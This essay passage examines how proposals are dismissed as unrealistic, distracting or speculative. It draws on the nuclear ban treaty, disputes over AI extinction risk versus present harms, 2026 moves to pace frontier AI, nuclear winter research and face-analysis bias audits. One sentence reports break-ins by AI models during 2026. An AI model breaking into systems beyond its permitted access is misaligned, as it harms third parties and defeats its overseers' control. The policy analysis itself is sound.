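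By 2025 the explanation was already weaker in Washington. Soares notes that Senator Cruz had asked Elon Musk on a podcast, rather dismissively, about "killer robots annihilating humanity", and that Vice President Vance had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development runs out of human control. When asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. He had taken the argument seriously enough to say what made it hard to act on, and his concern was China rather than how the warning sounded.

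## When an argument is called unrealistic or a distraction

Vice President Vance's worry about China was an objection to pausing AI, whatever he thought of the danger. Critics often shorten objections like this to calling a proposal unrealistic or a distraction from something more useful. The governments with nuclear weapons made both charges against the campaign that produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, and enough time has passed to check whether they were right.

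### From Oslo to the ban treaty

The campaign grew out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which most countries promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty recognises five nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and commits every party to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. In 2010 the parties agreed on a 64-point action plan and, for the first time, expressed concern about the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any use of nuclear weapons.

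Norway, a NATO member, followed this up with a conference in Oslo on 4 and 5 March 2013. Delegates from 127 countries attended, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Conference* (2013). The foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, concluded in the ministry's *Chair's summary Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2013) that probably no state or international body could cope with the immediate emergency after a nuclear detonation.

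None of the five recognised nuclear powers attended the Oslo meeting. *On Theories of Change* (Williams, 2026) quotes their joint statement, which warned that the meeting would "divert discussion away from practical steps" towards further reductions. They preferred a step-by-step approach, with measures such as agreeing cuts between Washington and Moscow, bringing a test ban into force and ending the production of bomb material. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors these meetings, replied that the official forum for such talks, the Conference on Disarmament, had done no substantive work for more than 15 years. The Conference decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

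At a second conference, in Nayarit, Mexico, in February 2014, the Mexican chair ended by calling for a legally binding ban. This surprised even Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian diplomat in charge of the third conference. Britain and the United States did attend the third conference, in Vienna in December 2014, along with more than 150 other states. Austria closed it by pledging to fill a "legal gap", because treaties banned biological and chemical weapons but not nuclear ones.

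When the 2015 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement, supporters of a ban on nuclear weapons turned to the United Nations General Assembly, where a majority can act without the nuclear powers' consent. In October 2016 one of its committees voted 123 to 38, with 16 abstentions, to begin negotiations. As talks opened the following March, the American ambassador, Nikki Haley, objected that a ban would leave "bad actors" such as North Korea armed while disarming countries that were trying to keep the peace. On 7 July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the treaty, the Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. The treaty took effect in January 2021, and more than 70 countries have joined it.

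### Whether Oslo diverted anyone

There is little sign that governments would have made more progress on practical disarmament steps without the conferences. Perkovich (2017), in *The Nuclear Ban Treaty*, cites a scorecard by the campaign group Reaching Critical Will, which found that by 2015 governments had made clear progress on five of the 22 disarmament actions agreed in 2010 and limited progress on six more. The main obstacles had nothing to do with the conferences. Three months after the Oslo conference, President Obama offered to cut deployed nuclear weapons by up to a third, and Russia did not reciprocate. Pakistan had been blocking talks on bomb material for years, and the US Senate would not ratify the test ban.

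Williams interviewed American officials from the Obama and first Trump administrations. They recalled that Rose Gottemoeller of the State Department was almost the only senior official who followed the conferences, and they rejected the word "boycott" partly because "nobody cared enough" to organise one. Their memories also count against the distraction charge, since conferences that so few senior officials followed can't have taken much of their time, though Williams does not draw that conclusion.

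The charge of distraction is stronger against the countries that did attend. One American ambassador asked why governments that wanted a treaty on bomb material weren't helping to pressure Pakistan. Austrian and Mexican diplomats could have spent those years doing so, but nothing in the interviews suggests that Pakistan would have given way.

### Who shut out whom

Nick Ritchie, a specialist in nuclear politics at the University of York, argues that "realism" protected the existing order. *A contestation of nuclear ontologies* (Ritchie, 2022) analyses statements by governments and campaigners from a decade of nuclear diplomacy. Ritchie finds that contestable assumptions, chiefly that states will always need nuclear weapons to deter aggression, pass for common sense. Anyone who starts from these assumptions will see disarmament as a distant hope and the people who demand it as emotional or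 naive. Cohn had heard analysts talk this way thirty years earlier. In a typical statement from 2014, France's ambassador contrasted the "pragmatic" step-by-step method with an "ideological approach" that, in the ambassador's view, sought to stigmatise rather than solve anything.

Ritchie is equally critical of attempts to build bridges between the two sides. He argues that they usually treat the nuclear powers' assumptions as neutral, and cites Williams's earlier suggestion that Non-Proliferation Treaty meetings might do best to avoid debating the ban at all. Kmentt makes a related complaint in *Time to engage seriously with the TPNW's security concerns* (European Leadership Network, 2024), where "TPNW" is the ban treaty's official abbreviation. He writes that supporters of nuclear weapons have "successfully claimed realism", but he thinks it is unrealistic to expect a system that depends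 on human judgement under pressure never to fail.

Williams replies that the organisers excluded the nuclear powers. The State Department offered to send an expert on responding to nuclear incidents to Nayarit, but Mexico published the agenda without accepting the offer. Austrian officials told the Americans before the Vienna conference that it was a factual exercise, then ended it with a pledge that pointed towards a ban. A former White House official recalled asking a leader of the ban movement what more the United States could do, and hearing, "I'm not interested in the U.S. doing more." Williams concludes that campaigners chose speed over membership and produced a treaty that cannot disarm anyone, because the states that have the weapons and most of the expertise in verifying their destruction were absent.

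Both writers have ties to the dispute. Ritchie worked with a United Nations research institute in support of the treaty. Williams was published by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, though a disclaimer states that the views are Williams's own. The officials were also defending decisions they had made about ten years earlier.

The officials told Williams that the five powers had not coordinated their absence from the conferences, but there is evidence that they did. Laura Kennedy, an American ambassador whom Williams interviewed, said in 2013 that Washington had decided to skip Oslo in consultation with the other four, according to the Arms Control Association's *Impacts of Nuclear Weapons Use Discussed*. Williams also reports that emails released under Britain's freedom of information law suggested that London had planned to attend but stayed away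 to preserve unity among the five. Any member of the United Nations could take part in the later negotiations on the treaty itself, but American officials told Williams that neither administration had seriously discussed doing so.

The organisers therefore did not turn away a willing participant, but by 2016 they had chosen a procedure that could go ahead without the nuclear powers. Müller and Wunderlich (2020) explain why in *Nuclear Disarmament without the Nuclear-Weapon States*. In 2005 the Bush administration refused to honour disarmament commitments made by its predecessor. In 2015, they write, the nuclear powers blocked measures they had accepted in 2010. Supporters of a ban concluded that any forum in which the nuclear powers had a veto would produce promises that those states could later drop. The nuclear powers would not enter a forum where they could be outvoted.

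### Three meanings of "unrealistic"

Someone who calls a proposal unrealistic may mean that it rests on a false claim, that it would not achieve its aim, or that people with power do not want it. Critics of the ban treaty meant all three at different times, and the evidence for each is different.

The claim most easily challenged as false is that the world would be safer without nuclear deterrence, the practice of preventing attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Matthew Harries, then at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, disputed that claim in *The Real "Problem" With a Ban Treaty?* (Ritchie and Harries, 2017). He pointed out that American nuclear protection is one reason allies have not built their own nuclear weapons, and argued that states under threat find deterrence useful, however unpleasant. Kmentt accepts that nobody can prove whether deterrence works. If so,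 neither side has shown that the other's basic view is false.

The critics' stronger argument is that the treaty is ineffective. Perkovich notes that even its supporters accept that it will not dismantle any weapons by itself. He doubts that a treaty would restrain Kim Jong Un if he were about to lose power. Harries adds that a country will not give up its weapons unless it can check that its rivals are doing the same, and the treaty left most of those details for later. Its verification method is based on the case of South Africa, which is thought to have had no more than ten nuclear weapons when it gave them up.

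Ritchie responded that the treaty was meant to make nuclear weapons illegitimate over time, as earlier campaigns had done with the slave trade and colonialism, and that if it failed, the world would be much as it was before. Critics argue that failure could do harm. In their view, campaigners can put pressure on democratic governments but have little influence over others, so the treaty might weaken NATO without affecting Russia. The Dutch case partly supports this. After a petition with 40,000 signatures, the Dutch parliament made its government attend the negotiations, and nothing comparable happened in Russia. But the Netherlands then voted against the treaty, so the pressure had limited effect even there.

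No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty in the nine years since it was adopted, and China and Russia are expanding their arsenals. By that measure, the treaty has not worked. Social norms can take generations to change, so Ritchie may still be right, but his forecast is very hard to test because it has no date.

The remaining meaning of "unrealistic", that powerful people do not want the proposal, can be self-fulfilling. American officials argued that a nuclear weapons ban could achieve little without the nuclear powers and their allies. In October 2016 they also sent NATO allies a paper that "strongly" encouraged them to vote no. Officials told Williams that they measured success by whether they kept allies out. They had ordinary reasons, since a country that joined the treaty could hardly keep taking part in NATO's nuclear planning. But the allies' absence was then only weak evidence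 that the ban was unworkable, because the people who cited it had helped cause it.

A prediction of failure can also cause failure without any lobbying. Suppose two rival governments are each deciding whether to give up a weapon. Each scores the outcome as 3 if both disarm, 2 if it alone stays armed, 1 if both stay armed and 0 if it alone disarms. Let p be a government's estimate of the chance that its rival will disarm. Disarming scores 3p on average and staying armed scores 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so disarming is better whenever p is above one half. If advisers persuade both governments that disarmament is unrealistic and that p is only 40 percent, both will stay armed and the advisers will appear to have been right.

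This works only if each government would rather disarm if the other did. If staying armed alone is worth 4, then staying armed is worth 1 + 3p, which beats 3p however optimistic a government is about the other disarming. The governments would then need inspections or penalties that changed the scores, and a critic who said the proposal lacked these would be making a sound point about its effectiveness.

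One way to tell the meanings apart is to ask whether a proposal would work if its opponents changed their minds. Müller and Wunderlich write that Obama "removed the stigma of irrealism" from the disarmament movement when he adopted the goal of a world without nuclear weapons in 2009. His speech did not change the technical problems of abolition, so the stigma must have come at least partly from the lack of powerful supporters.

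### The distraction charge in AI

In the nuclear dispute, powerful governments accused outsiders of distracting people, but in the AI debate this accusation comes most often from the AI ethics camp, whose members see themselves as the outsiders. They say talk of extinction draws attention and money away from people AI systems are harming now.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) collected versions of this argument from the press, including a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, and set out its premises. According to the argument, talk of existential risk has four effects that distract from present harms: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation, helps companies steer public debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems.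 For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, did grow, reaching $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure. But Swoboda and colleagues think the release of ChatGPT led to both the funding and the worry about AI risk, and that this is a better explanation than the worry leading to the funding. More investment could also pay for work on present harms.

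Academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the 2023 extinction statement alongside executives. Business leaders have dominated policy debates in many industries, usually by playing risks down, as tobacco companies did. Executives therefore don't need talk of extinction to be influential, though such talk may still have given them extra influence.

The evidence offered on how companies frame the debate is thinner. One example is that Google's chief executive took an image generator offline in 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, which shows a company responding to a present problem. Another is a complaint that OpenAI's contracts discouraged employees from reporting safety concerns to regulators. A company could do both and still prefer to talk in public about the distant future.

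As evidence from legislation, they cite California, where Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed SB 1047, which dealt with catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Events have since weakened this part of their case. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, another bill on the most advanced models, and by December 2026 members of Congress had made three major proposals about such models. Politicians now write laws with future systems in mind, but that still would not show that they neglected present harms as a result.

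The distraction argument depends most on the assumption that attention is fixed, so one subject can gain it only if another loses it. Swoboda and colleagues reject this as a general rule but accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone worried about bias might want developers to spend their effort on cleaning training data, which might do nothing to prevent a loss of control. One co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so the paper is not neutral, but it states the premises clearly enough for anyone to check them.

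People who call an argument a distraction often point to a falling share of attention, but the share can fall while the amount rises. Suppose a committee spends 20 hours a year on AI, all of them on present harms. Alarm about extinction then leads it to spend 30 hours, eight of them on extinction. The share for present harms falls from 100 percent to 73 percent, but the time spent on them rises from 20 hours to 22. If the committee cannot find extra hours, the eight hours on extinction leave only 12 for present harms. The charge is right only in this second case, and one would need the committee's diary to tell which case applies.

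### Testing the charge on the public

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the charge that existential risk arguments are a distraction. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its benefits or its immediate harms, such as bias. All of them then rated how much various risks worried them.

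The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophic risks and did not reduce concern about immediate ones. Whichever headlines they read, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks. Because participants were randomly assigned their headlines, this is good evidence about cause, and with so many participants, the study would probably have detected a large drop in concern. But participants could be very worried about every risk at once, while a minister who funds one programme may have to cut another. Reading a few headlines is also much less exposure than years of news coverage.

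In a 2023 essay, Erich Grunewald used evidence from outside the laboratory to argue that attention to existential risk had probably not distracted from current harms. According to Swoboda and colleagues, who rely heavily on the essay, Grunewald found that Google searches related to AI ethics had grown or held steady as interest in existential risk rose, that ethics organisations were still raising money, and that policymakers were still acting on current harms. These findings count against a severe distraction effect but cannot rule out a mild one, because the arrival of ChatGPT increased interest in AI generally, and ethics work might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction.

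Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Grunewald measured how officials spend their time, which bills a committee takes up first or how a regulator divides its staff, which are the resources most likely to be fixed, at least in the short run. One British decision shows what a trade-off can look like. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Members of the ethics camp could reasonably call that a loss. But the change also removed "safety" from the institute's name, and it came days after Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". A wish to please Washington would explain the decision at least as well as a preoccupation with extinction.

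A researcher could test whether discussion of existential risk has distracted legislators from present harms by counting the hearings, bills and staff hours that several parliaments gave to each kind of harm before and after 2023. If it has, the parliaments that discussed extinction most should have done less about discrimination and surveillance than their earlier record would suggest.

### The path of proposals to slow AI

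Proposals to slow AI development are among those most often called unrealistic. An open letter in March 2023 called for a pause, but no laboratory paused. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, responded that there was "no realistic way to implement a moratorium" unless governments stepped in, and that it would be terrible policy if they did. His first objection concerns whether a pause could work and his second whether it is desirable, so evidence that a pause could work would not answer the second.

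The extinction statement of May 2023 avoided the problem of seeming unrealistic by proposing no specific policy. Campaigners kept asking for stronger action. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not.

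That changed on 28 July 2026, when AI company employees published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and later 1,171. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, and several Anthropic founders. They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" that progress.

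The letter asked for the option to slow down, but did not ask anyone to do so yet. Some readers would not have known this from the news, because ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) described the employees as urging the government to slow development. Some signatories did want a slowdown, though the statement they all signed was milder. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, wrote in a personal comment beneath the letter that "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

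The wording also addressed critics' objection to the 2023 letter that no company would stop while its rivals carried on. The employees agreed, and made that competitive pressure their reason for asking a government to act. In terms of the two-government example, they were asking for inspections and agreements that would change the scores, as well as for more trust. They did not show that such tools can be built. Checking that a rival is not secretly training a powerful model is an unsolved problem in both engineering and diplomacy.

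In September, the month Jacob Coxon resigned, Amodei publicly called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. On 14 September, the Associated Press reported, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". On 29 September, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the administration had begun to use "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, so the accord's title did not mean that the president had accepted the danger.

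Amodei published a detailed plan in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. A company that built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

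Trump said in early November that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. According to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The White House nevertheless announced on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

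By then Congress had three major proposals before it, which the newsletter Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three, none of which is law, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would go furthest towards a slowdown by letting the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

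### Why slowing down became discussable

The dates alone are not enough to conclude that the letter led to Amodei's plan and the plan led to the bills. Trahan's bill, for example, is a revision of an earlier version, and the companies and the White House may have been negotiating the accord before Trump made the "hoax" remark.

This is partly because the proposal had changed. In 2023 campaigners asked for an immediate halt of at least six months. In 2026 the employees asked for tools that might be used later, and Amodei asked for a wait of two or three months at particular points. A politician could reject the first proposal and accept the later ones without having changed their mind. Officials had treated nuclear abolition similarly after 2007, when they adopted it as a distant goal but kept modernising the weapons.

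The supporters had changed as well. Critics could not easily tell a chief scientist that they did not understand the technology, and could no longer say that no company would ever accept a slowdown, because several chief executives had called for one. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary, which was also the purpose of the 2023 statement. The list of supporters explains a change within the industry better than it explains Washington's response. Trump still spoke of a hoax after the letter, Amodei's support for it and Coxon's resignation.

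New evidence, such as the summer's break-ins by AI models, may have mattered more to officials. Companies were also reporting that AI did a growing share of their research. Some of the proposals fit this explanation well. The SAFE AI Act, for example, would make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, which a legislator might write after reading about the break-ins. But campaigners had called for testing, audits and liability for years before the break-ins, so legislators may have used the incidents to justify ideas they already had.

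Commercial and electoral interests could produce the same pattern. A company that wants to slow down loses less if its rivals must slow down too, and a company that is ahead may welcome rules that keep others behind. Public attention to AI had surged, and members of Congress faced elections in November 2026. Early drafts of the bills and interviews with the staff who wrote them could show which of these reasons mattered most.

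The accord and the companies' promises are also weak evidence of whether officials accept the argument about extinction. A president who thinks AI will never destroy humanity can still want auditors because he worries about hacking or a scandal at a company he has praised. Policymakers can act on part of a proposal while still rejecting its advocates' reasons for it. Advocates gain from this, but officials who adopted a rule because of hacking may drop it when the hacking stops.

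Advocates who want firmer support disagree about whether to seek it from the public. In *Don't Build an AI Safety Movement* (2025), the policy analyst Anton Leicht warned against doing so, arguing that the people who start a mass movement cannot keep control of it. In Leicht's view, a large movement would shift to other demands, because most people's complaints about AI have little to do with extinction, and opponents would portray it as the creation of a few rich donors. Safety advocates could then lose their reputation for careful technical advice, which is what gets them meetings with officials.

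The events of 2026 fit that warning in one respect, since the most visible pressure came from employees and executives rather than marches. But public alarm grew in the same months, and nobody knows whether the White House would have wanted an accord without it. The ban treaty's history suggests that both approaches have drawbacks. Campaigners who stopped waiting for the nuclear powers got a treaty within a few years, but it has not removed any weapons. Most of the steps in the step-by-step approach stalled, though the diplomats who kept to it stayed on good terms with the nuclear powers.

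## When an argument is called speculative

An official can believe that a proposal would work and still reject it because the harm it addresses has not happened yet. Critics call arguments about such harms speculative, hypothetical or unproven, and that may describe the evidence fairly. But someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends partly on how much harm would result from acting unnecessarily or failing to act when needed.

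### How much evidence is enough

Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that this judgement depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. A drug company needs very strong evidence that its product does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, while a factory needs much less to conclude that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

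Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists can avoid the problem by reporting a probability and leaving the decision to others. Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted a hypothesis about what the probability is. Heather Douglas gave a more concrete answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using research on whether dioxin causes cancer. Between 1978 and 1990, three groups of pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and counted different numbers of tumours. Counting borderline growths as cancer could lead to needless regulation, while leaving them out could keep people exposed to a poison. The pathologists' choices about these growths shape the data from which any probability is calculated.

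Douglas thinks that the harm an error would cause can properly affect how much evidence scientists demand, but that wanting a conclusion to be true is never evidence for it.

The same idea gives policymakers a decision threshold, the probability of harm above which acting is worth the cost. The threshold equals the cost of acting divided by the loss it would prevent. Suppose a safety rule costs $2 billion and would prevent a $50 billion disaster. The threshold is 2/50, or 4 percent. An official who puts the chance of disaster at 10 percent should support the rule, even though the disaster will probably never happen.

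This calculation assumes that the rule always works, has no harmful side effects and costs the same whether or not disaster was coming. If the rule would prevent only half the damage, the threshold doubles to 8 percent. The calculation also assumes that the official cares about average outcomes, can measure costs and losses on one scale, and has to decide now. If good evidence will arrive next year and the disaster can't happen before then, waiting may be better.

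When the possible loss is as large as extinction, the threshold falls close to zero, and almost any frightening story seems to justify almost any precaution. The formula is useful only if some evidence supports the probability and someone has checked whether the precaution could itself cause a catastrophe.

### From burning cities to failed harvests

Nuclear winter is the idea that smoke from burning cities could darken and cool the Earth after a nuclear war. Nobody can test it directly, so researchers break it into steps and study each one using theory, models and similar events such as forest fires.

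*Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) describes the steps that lead to nuclear winter. Warheads set fire to cities. How much burns depends on the weather, the buildings and whether separate fires merge into a firestorm, a mass fire that draws in wind from every side. The fires produce soot, which absorbs sunlight. Rain washes some of it out, and hot air carries the rest upwards, where sunlight may heat it and lift it further. Soot in the lower atmosphere soon comes down, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above most weather, can stay for years and spread around the world. The ground then receives less sunlight, temperatures and rainfall drop, and crops may fail even in countries that took no part in the war.

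Uncertainty grows with each step in this chain. The amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere is roughly the area burned multiplied by the fuel per square kilometre, the soot per tonne of fuel, and the share of soot that rises high enough. If each of those four numbers could be half or double the best guess, the highest estimate is 256 times the lowest.

### Sagan and his critics

Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan introduced the idea of nuclear winter in the journal *Science* on 23 December 1983. In their main scenario, the United States and the Soviet Union exploded 5,000 megatons of weapons. About a month later, temperatures on land had fallen to around minus 20 degrees Celsius, and they stayed below normal for 300 days. Critics objected to the model because it treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, left out climate feedbacks and handled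 rain crudely. The five scientists also acknowledged large uncertainties.

By then the public had heard the conclusion. Sagan, an astronomer who presented the television series *Cosmos*, had announced it on 30 October in *Parade*, a Sunday supplement that went to more than 10 million Americans. Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* describes the reaction. Sagan had not done much of the science, but his co-authors needed a famous ally. Three of them worked at a NASA research centre whose director was afraid of antagonising the Reagan administration, and Sagan persuaded him to drop his objections.

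Sagan's fame also meant that people judged the theory by what they thought of him. The columnist William F. Buckley called him arrogant, and some scientists resented him for using his celebrity for advocacy. Supporters of the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles, attacked him personally because the theory implied that even a few warheads that got through might chill the planet. Sagan made himself an easier target by stressing the most extreme predictions in public.

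Sagan also proposed a remedy that many officials disliked, which was to cut the world's arsenals below the number of warheads that could cause a nuclear winter. He put that number at between 500 and 2,000. His best-known scientific opponent was Edward Teller, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory. According to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), Teller called Sagan a "propagandizer" but did not directly dispute that cooling could happen, arguing instead that there were too many uncertainties to know.

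Teller was right about the uncertainties, but those uncertainties did not show that the danger was small. Over the next eight years, scientists in the United States, the Soviet Union, Germany and Australia did 11 full studies with better models. Many found less cooling than the first paper had, but most still found serious effects around the world.

Congress held several hearings on the argument, with Sagan and his critics as witnesses, and ordered the Defense Department to review the research. In 1985 the department replied that the possibility of climatic effects only strengthened the existing policy of preventing nuclear war through deterrence. Scouras and colleagues found that others also used the theory to support what they already wanted. Reagan cited it in support of missile defence, and the Soviet government cited it against American plans for limited nuclear war. It is unclear whether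 either country changed its nuclear policy because of the theory.

The Defense Department's position may have been reasonable. If deep cuts in arsenals would make war more likely, they would increase the risk of the disaster they were meant to soften. Officials who believed this needed a higher probability of nuclear winter than Sagan did before they would cut weapons. But this belief was no reason to avoid further research, which had no effect on deterrence.

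### Why interest faded

Research on whether nuclear war could change the climate had almost stopped by 1994, although nobody had disproved the claim that it could. Scouras and colleagues think the main reason was the end of the Cold War, which made a large nuclear war seem unlikely. They also blame the lack of practical remedies, the unresolved science and the mixing of science with politics. People who disliked the proposed remedies found it convenient to question the research.

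The end of the Cold War can't fully explain why American officials showed little interest, because their interest stayed low after India and Pakistan built up their arsenals and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons. But Scouras and colleagues worked from published documents, which rarely show whether an official ignored a theory because it seemed disreputable or because something else was more urgent.

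In 2007, some of the original researchers estimated that a smaller nuclear war, between India and Pakistan, would cool the world by about 1.25 degrees for years and reduce rainfall and snowfall by 10 percent. A 2014 study by some of the same researchers found similar effects, with cooling that reached 1.6 degrees after about five years. But in 2018 a team at Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory, studied the same war using the same climate model and found no nuclear winter.

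The two groups mainly disagreed about fires. The Los Alamos team calculated that much less smoke would rise into the stratosphere. Its critics replied that fires in densely populated Indian and Pakistani cities would have more fuel than the fire the team had modelled, and might become firestorms. In 2020 researchers at Livermore found more cooling than the Los Alamos team had, but it didn't last as long as the 2014 study had predicted.

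Ross attributes the disagreement largely to where the scientists work. Those at universities and civilian agencies have generally found severe effects, while those at weapons laboratories have generally stressed the uncertainties. The 2020 study doesn't fit this account well. It came from the laboratory where Teller had worked, yet it moved the estimate back towards the civilian scientists', which a sceptic who checked only the study's source would miss.

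### The 2025 review

In 2021 Congress asked for a new assessment of the environmental effects of nuclear war, and a National Academies committee of scientists published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* in June 2025. The committee reviewed existing research but did not run its own models, and its remit excluded radioactive fallout. It found major uncertainties at every stage, from how many weapons the combatants would use to how societies would respond.

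Scientists understand some stages much better than others. The National Academies committee judged that they can simulate the climate fairly well but know far less about how modern cities would burn and what the fires would emit. Predictions about ecosystems and economies are also weak. Most researchers agree that the world would cool substantially if a great deal of soot reached the stratosphere, but they disagree about whether that much soot would get there.

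Plausible nuclear wars are also smaller now. Earlier studies often assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, whereas the committee's largest scenario has 2,000. So even if the 1983 calculation were entirely correct, it would not predict the effects of a war today.

Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects of nuclear war* reports that speakers at the launch advised researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes. That advice is good for working out what is most likely but less useful for deciding what to prepare for, because an unlikely famine that kills billions could matter more than a likely cooling of half a degree. The agency that runs the weapons laboratories paid for the National Academies study, though Congress had ordered it and the committee did not side with the laboratories' scientists.

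After more than forty years, nobody has confirmed or refuted the nuclear winter hypothesis. The most extreme early figures have not held up well, but the mechanism remains plausible. Part of the remaining uncertainty comes from neglect, since researchers could have measured what burns in modern cities, and what the smoke contains, at any time in the 1990s. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

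### Measuring bias in face analysis

Members of the AI ethics camp usually argue from harms that have already happened, but critics can still call their arguments speculative. The dispute over face analysis shows that critics can accept a measurement and still deny that it is evidence of the harm.

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, tested three commercial programs that guess whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. The test used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. For lighter-skinned men, the error rate was at most 0.8 percent in all three programs. For darker-skinned women, it was 20.8 percent for Microsoft, 34.5 percent for the Chinese company Face++ and 34.7 percent for IBM.

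Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test in a follow-up, *Actionable Auditing*, published in January 2019. The three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5 percent for Microsoft, 4.1 percent for Face++ and 17 percent for IBM. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Rekognition, a program Amazon was selling to police. It got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong 31.4 percent of the time and made no errors on lighter-skinned men.

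Amazon objected that the researchers had used an outdated version of its software, and said that its own test of a newer version on about 12,000 images had found no significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups. It also objected that they had tested face analysis, by having the software guess people's gender, rather than face recognition, which police use to identify people by comparing photographs. Amazon added that it advised police to accept only matches with a confidence score of at least 99 percent.

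The two tasks are different, and a program can be bad at one and good at the other. But Amazon was asking people to trust a private test, and the audit was still a reason to check whether recognition had a similar problem. That spring, a group of AI researchers including Yoshua Bengio publicly asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American standards agency, published much stronger evidence about face recognition in December 2019. It had tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs. Many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces in one-to-one matching, which checks whether two photographs show the same person, as when someone unlocks a phone. African American women had the highest rates of false matches in one-to-many searching, which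 looks for a face in a database, as police do with a picture of a suspect. However, some of the most accurate algorithms showed little difference between groups in these searches.

The agency had found unequal error rates in face matching, the task that Amazon said the auditors had overlooked. Its results did not confirm the error rates in *Gender Shades*, because it had not tested gender classification. They also did not show that Rekognition was biased at matching faces, because Amazon had not submitted it. A hundredfold difference can be between two small rates, such as one false match in 100,000 and one in 1,000, but small rates matter when police search millions of photographs.

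In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he did not commit, after a face recognition search wrongly matched him to a picture from a shop's camera. Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition that June and extended the suspension indefinitely in 2021. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would stop offering software that guesses gender.

The best algorithms have improved greatly since 2019, but the problem remains. In December 2025 Britain's Home Office published tests of the software police used to search their national database. At one low-confidence setting, the software produced false matches in 0.04 percent of searches for white people, 4 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement.

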